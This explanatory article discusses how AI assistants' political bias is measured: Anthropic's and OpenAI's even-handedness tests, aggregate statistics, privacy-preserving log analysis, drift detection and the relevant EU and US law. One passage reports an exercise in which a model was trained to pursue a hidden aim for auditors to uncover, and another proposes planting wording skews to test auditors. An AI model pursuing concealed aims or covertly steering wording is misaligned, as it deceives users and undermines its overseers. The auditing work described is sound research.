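Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without, so the scores aren't a like-for-like comparison of the apps. When GPT-5 replaced Claude as the grader, its verdicts matched Claude's on 92% of pairs. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

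Anthropic wants Claude to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, but the evaluation doesn't score this separately. The company acknowledges that a crude measure, such as comparing the lengths of two answers, wouldn't detect that one uses more persuasive language. The grader might notice such language, but a high score doesn't show that the grader checked for it.

Outsiders can check Anthropic's work more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone with API access can rerun the test on Claude or a rival model. OpenAI published only sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so readers can understand the method but can't reproduce the scores.

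OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer version of its test. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had scored 99% for even-handedness. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no stated number of pairs, grader or margin of error for that result. The site ran its own 36 pairs through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from another company passed 34 to 36 of them. Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm 99%, because a model with a true rate of 90% would pass all 36 about 2% of the time.

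### What an average can hide

Anthropic's 2025 test averages nine pairs per topic and gives every pair equal weight. A model could fail all nine pairs on immigration, pass the other 1,341 and score 99.3%. Someone who asked it only about immigration would never get an even-handed pair of answers. Publishing a score for each topic would expose the problem, although nine pairs can reveal only a large skew.

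Averaging over all of an assistant's answers can hide bias on particular topics. OpenAI ran its grader on a sample of real traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. As the company says, this is partly because people rarely send politically slanted questions. If 90,000 out of a billion answers were about council cuts, and all of those but no others were biased, the rate would be only 0.009%. Users send ChatGPT billions of prompts a day, according to Wang and colleagues, so a rate just under 0.01% could mean more than 100,000 biased answers daily. The share of political answers that showed bias would be a more useful measure.

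Skews in opposite directions can also cancel out. If memory moves answers 0.08 points left for Democrats and 0.08 points right for Republicans, and the two groups are equally large, the average movement is zero.

### Counting words in private conversations

Logs contain enough answers to break the results down by topic and group, but they also contain medical worries and work secrets. A company can analyse them without staff reading them. In a typical system, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software then sorts similar summaries into clusters. Analysts see only descriptions of clusters with a minimum number of users.

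A summary may replace "slash" with "reduce", which would erase the very thing a study of vocabulary is looking for. The software should therefore count the chosen word pairs in the original answers and pass on only the totals. For stronger protection, the company can add random noise to each total, a method called differential privacy. If each user can change a total by at most one, the standard version adds noise with a typical size of

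√2 / ε

where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 0.1, the noise is about 14. It would hardly affect a comparison of 6,000 uses of "slash" with 4,000, but it would swamp a comparison of 12 with 8. The protection therefore works against finding a skew that affects only a small group.

Even perfect counts of the assistant's word choices would leave the cause of any difference between parties uncertain, since people of different parties ask different questions. A company could test this by rerunning a sample of logged questions without the assistant's stored memory of the user. Outsiders can't repeat such work unless the company gives them access or users donate their conversations.

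### Detecting a silent change of model

A company may replace the model behind an app without telling users, which makes an audit of the old model poor evidence about the new one. Some model names in APIs include a date and refer to a fixed version, while others end in "latest" and refer to whatever version is current. A researcher can check for changes by sending the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

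Suppose "slash" appears in 100 of 200 answers one week and 124 of 200 the next. In a permutation test, software pools the 400 answers, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 200, and records how often the number of answers containing "slash" differs by at least 24 between the groups. This would happen in about 2% of splits, so chance is an unlikely explanation, provided the answers are independent. But if each weekly test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Weekly checks therefore need a stricter threshold, and so do searches of many words.

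The test also can't show what changed, because new weights, an edited system prompt or a different source of search results could each make "slash" more common. Companies sometimes try a new version on some users first, so a change might appear in one account but not another.

### Looking inside the model, and testing the auditors

A researcher who has the weights can give the model the beginning of the Ashby story and read off the probability of "slash" instead of counting words. A rise from 0.50 to 0.53 would be visible after one calculation per version, while detecting it by counting takes about 4,350 answers in each group. Some APIs also provide these probabilities, but OpenAI's did not for GPT-5, according to the Anthropic appendix.

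An auditor who has the weights may still not think to check the right word. One way to test auditors is to have one team train a model to pursue a hidden aim and have other teams try to discover it. In an exercise of this kind that Anthropic published in 2025, three of the four teams found the aim. The team that failed was the only one without access to the weights and the training data.

The same design would work for word choice. A developer could train several copies of a model to write "slash" more often about one party's councils, some in 53% of stories and others in 60% or 70%, and mix them with untouched copies. The results would show how small a skew the auditors could find, and the untouched copies would show how often they raised false alarms. However, a planted habit may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident, and auditors in an exercise know there may be a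 skew to find.

### What the law requires

No law discussed here specifically limits skewed wording. The European Union's AI Act and Digital Services Act contain duties that might cover some cases, and the United States has rules for the models its federal agencies buy.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not to use manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
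| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | To document general-purpose models and, for the most powerful, to assess and reduce systemic risks | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | To tell people they are dealing with AI, and to mark or disclose some AI-made content | 2 August 2026 in the original timetable |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | For very large platforms and search engines, to assess and reduce systemic risks | August 2023 for the first ones designated |
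| US Executive Order 14319 | For federal contractors, to supply models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies |

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law does not prohibit biased editing by AI. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, but it entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of them, mainly those for high-risk systems.

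They argue that Article 53 does not clearly require a developer to test whether its model pushes texts in one direction. The high-risk category covers systems intended to influence elections or votes, which is not the stated purpose of a tool for polishing posts. Article 50 requires disclosure of AI-written text only when it informs the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Readers would also learn from such a notice only that a machine wrote the text, not which way it leans.

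Biased outputs may count as a systemic risk under either Act, though Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt it. The Digital Services Act covers "foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections, so a platform can't wait for proof of harm. For the AI Act, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, including the strategic distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour. The word "strategic" would be hard to apply to a bias left over from training.

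Their analysis does not discuss the ban in Article 5, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban has several conditions, and steering by word choice would have to meet all of them:

- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A secret instruction to write "slash" about one party's councils might qualify as the second kind. An accidental skew probably would not, and "slash" is hardly subliminal when it is printed on the screen.
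- **Effect on a decision.** The technique must aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Thinking a little less of the council is not a decision, but voting against it is.
- **Harm.** The result must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Whether a changed vote counts is unsettled, and the harm from a slightly lower opinion of a mayor would be very hard to establish.

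The ban covers effects on groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could rely on experiments that compare groups of readers. It also doesn't require an intention to cause the harm. But the shifts researchers have measured from single words are small, and none of the experiments measured how an assistant's labels affect actual votes. Article 5 therefore partly covers deliberate steering with serious consequences, but not accidental skew or small changes of opinion. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* overstates the case in its title, but it is right about most of the effects in the study it describes.

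The Digital Services Act does more to help outsiders check. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data on systemic risks. An assistant built into a large social network is covered as part of the platform, but a separate chatbot is covered only if it qualifies as a platform or search engine itself.

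The American order, signed in July 2025, calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and tells developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. This wording permits a disclosed lean and does not cover accidental ones. The government's guidance of December 2025 tells agencies to write the order's principles into their contracts for language models. Vendors can show compliance with documents such as system prompts and evaluations, generally without handing over the weights. The order applies only to what federal agencies buy, so it does not cover the version of an assistant that the public uses.
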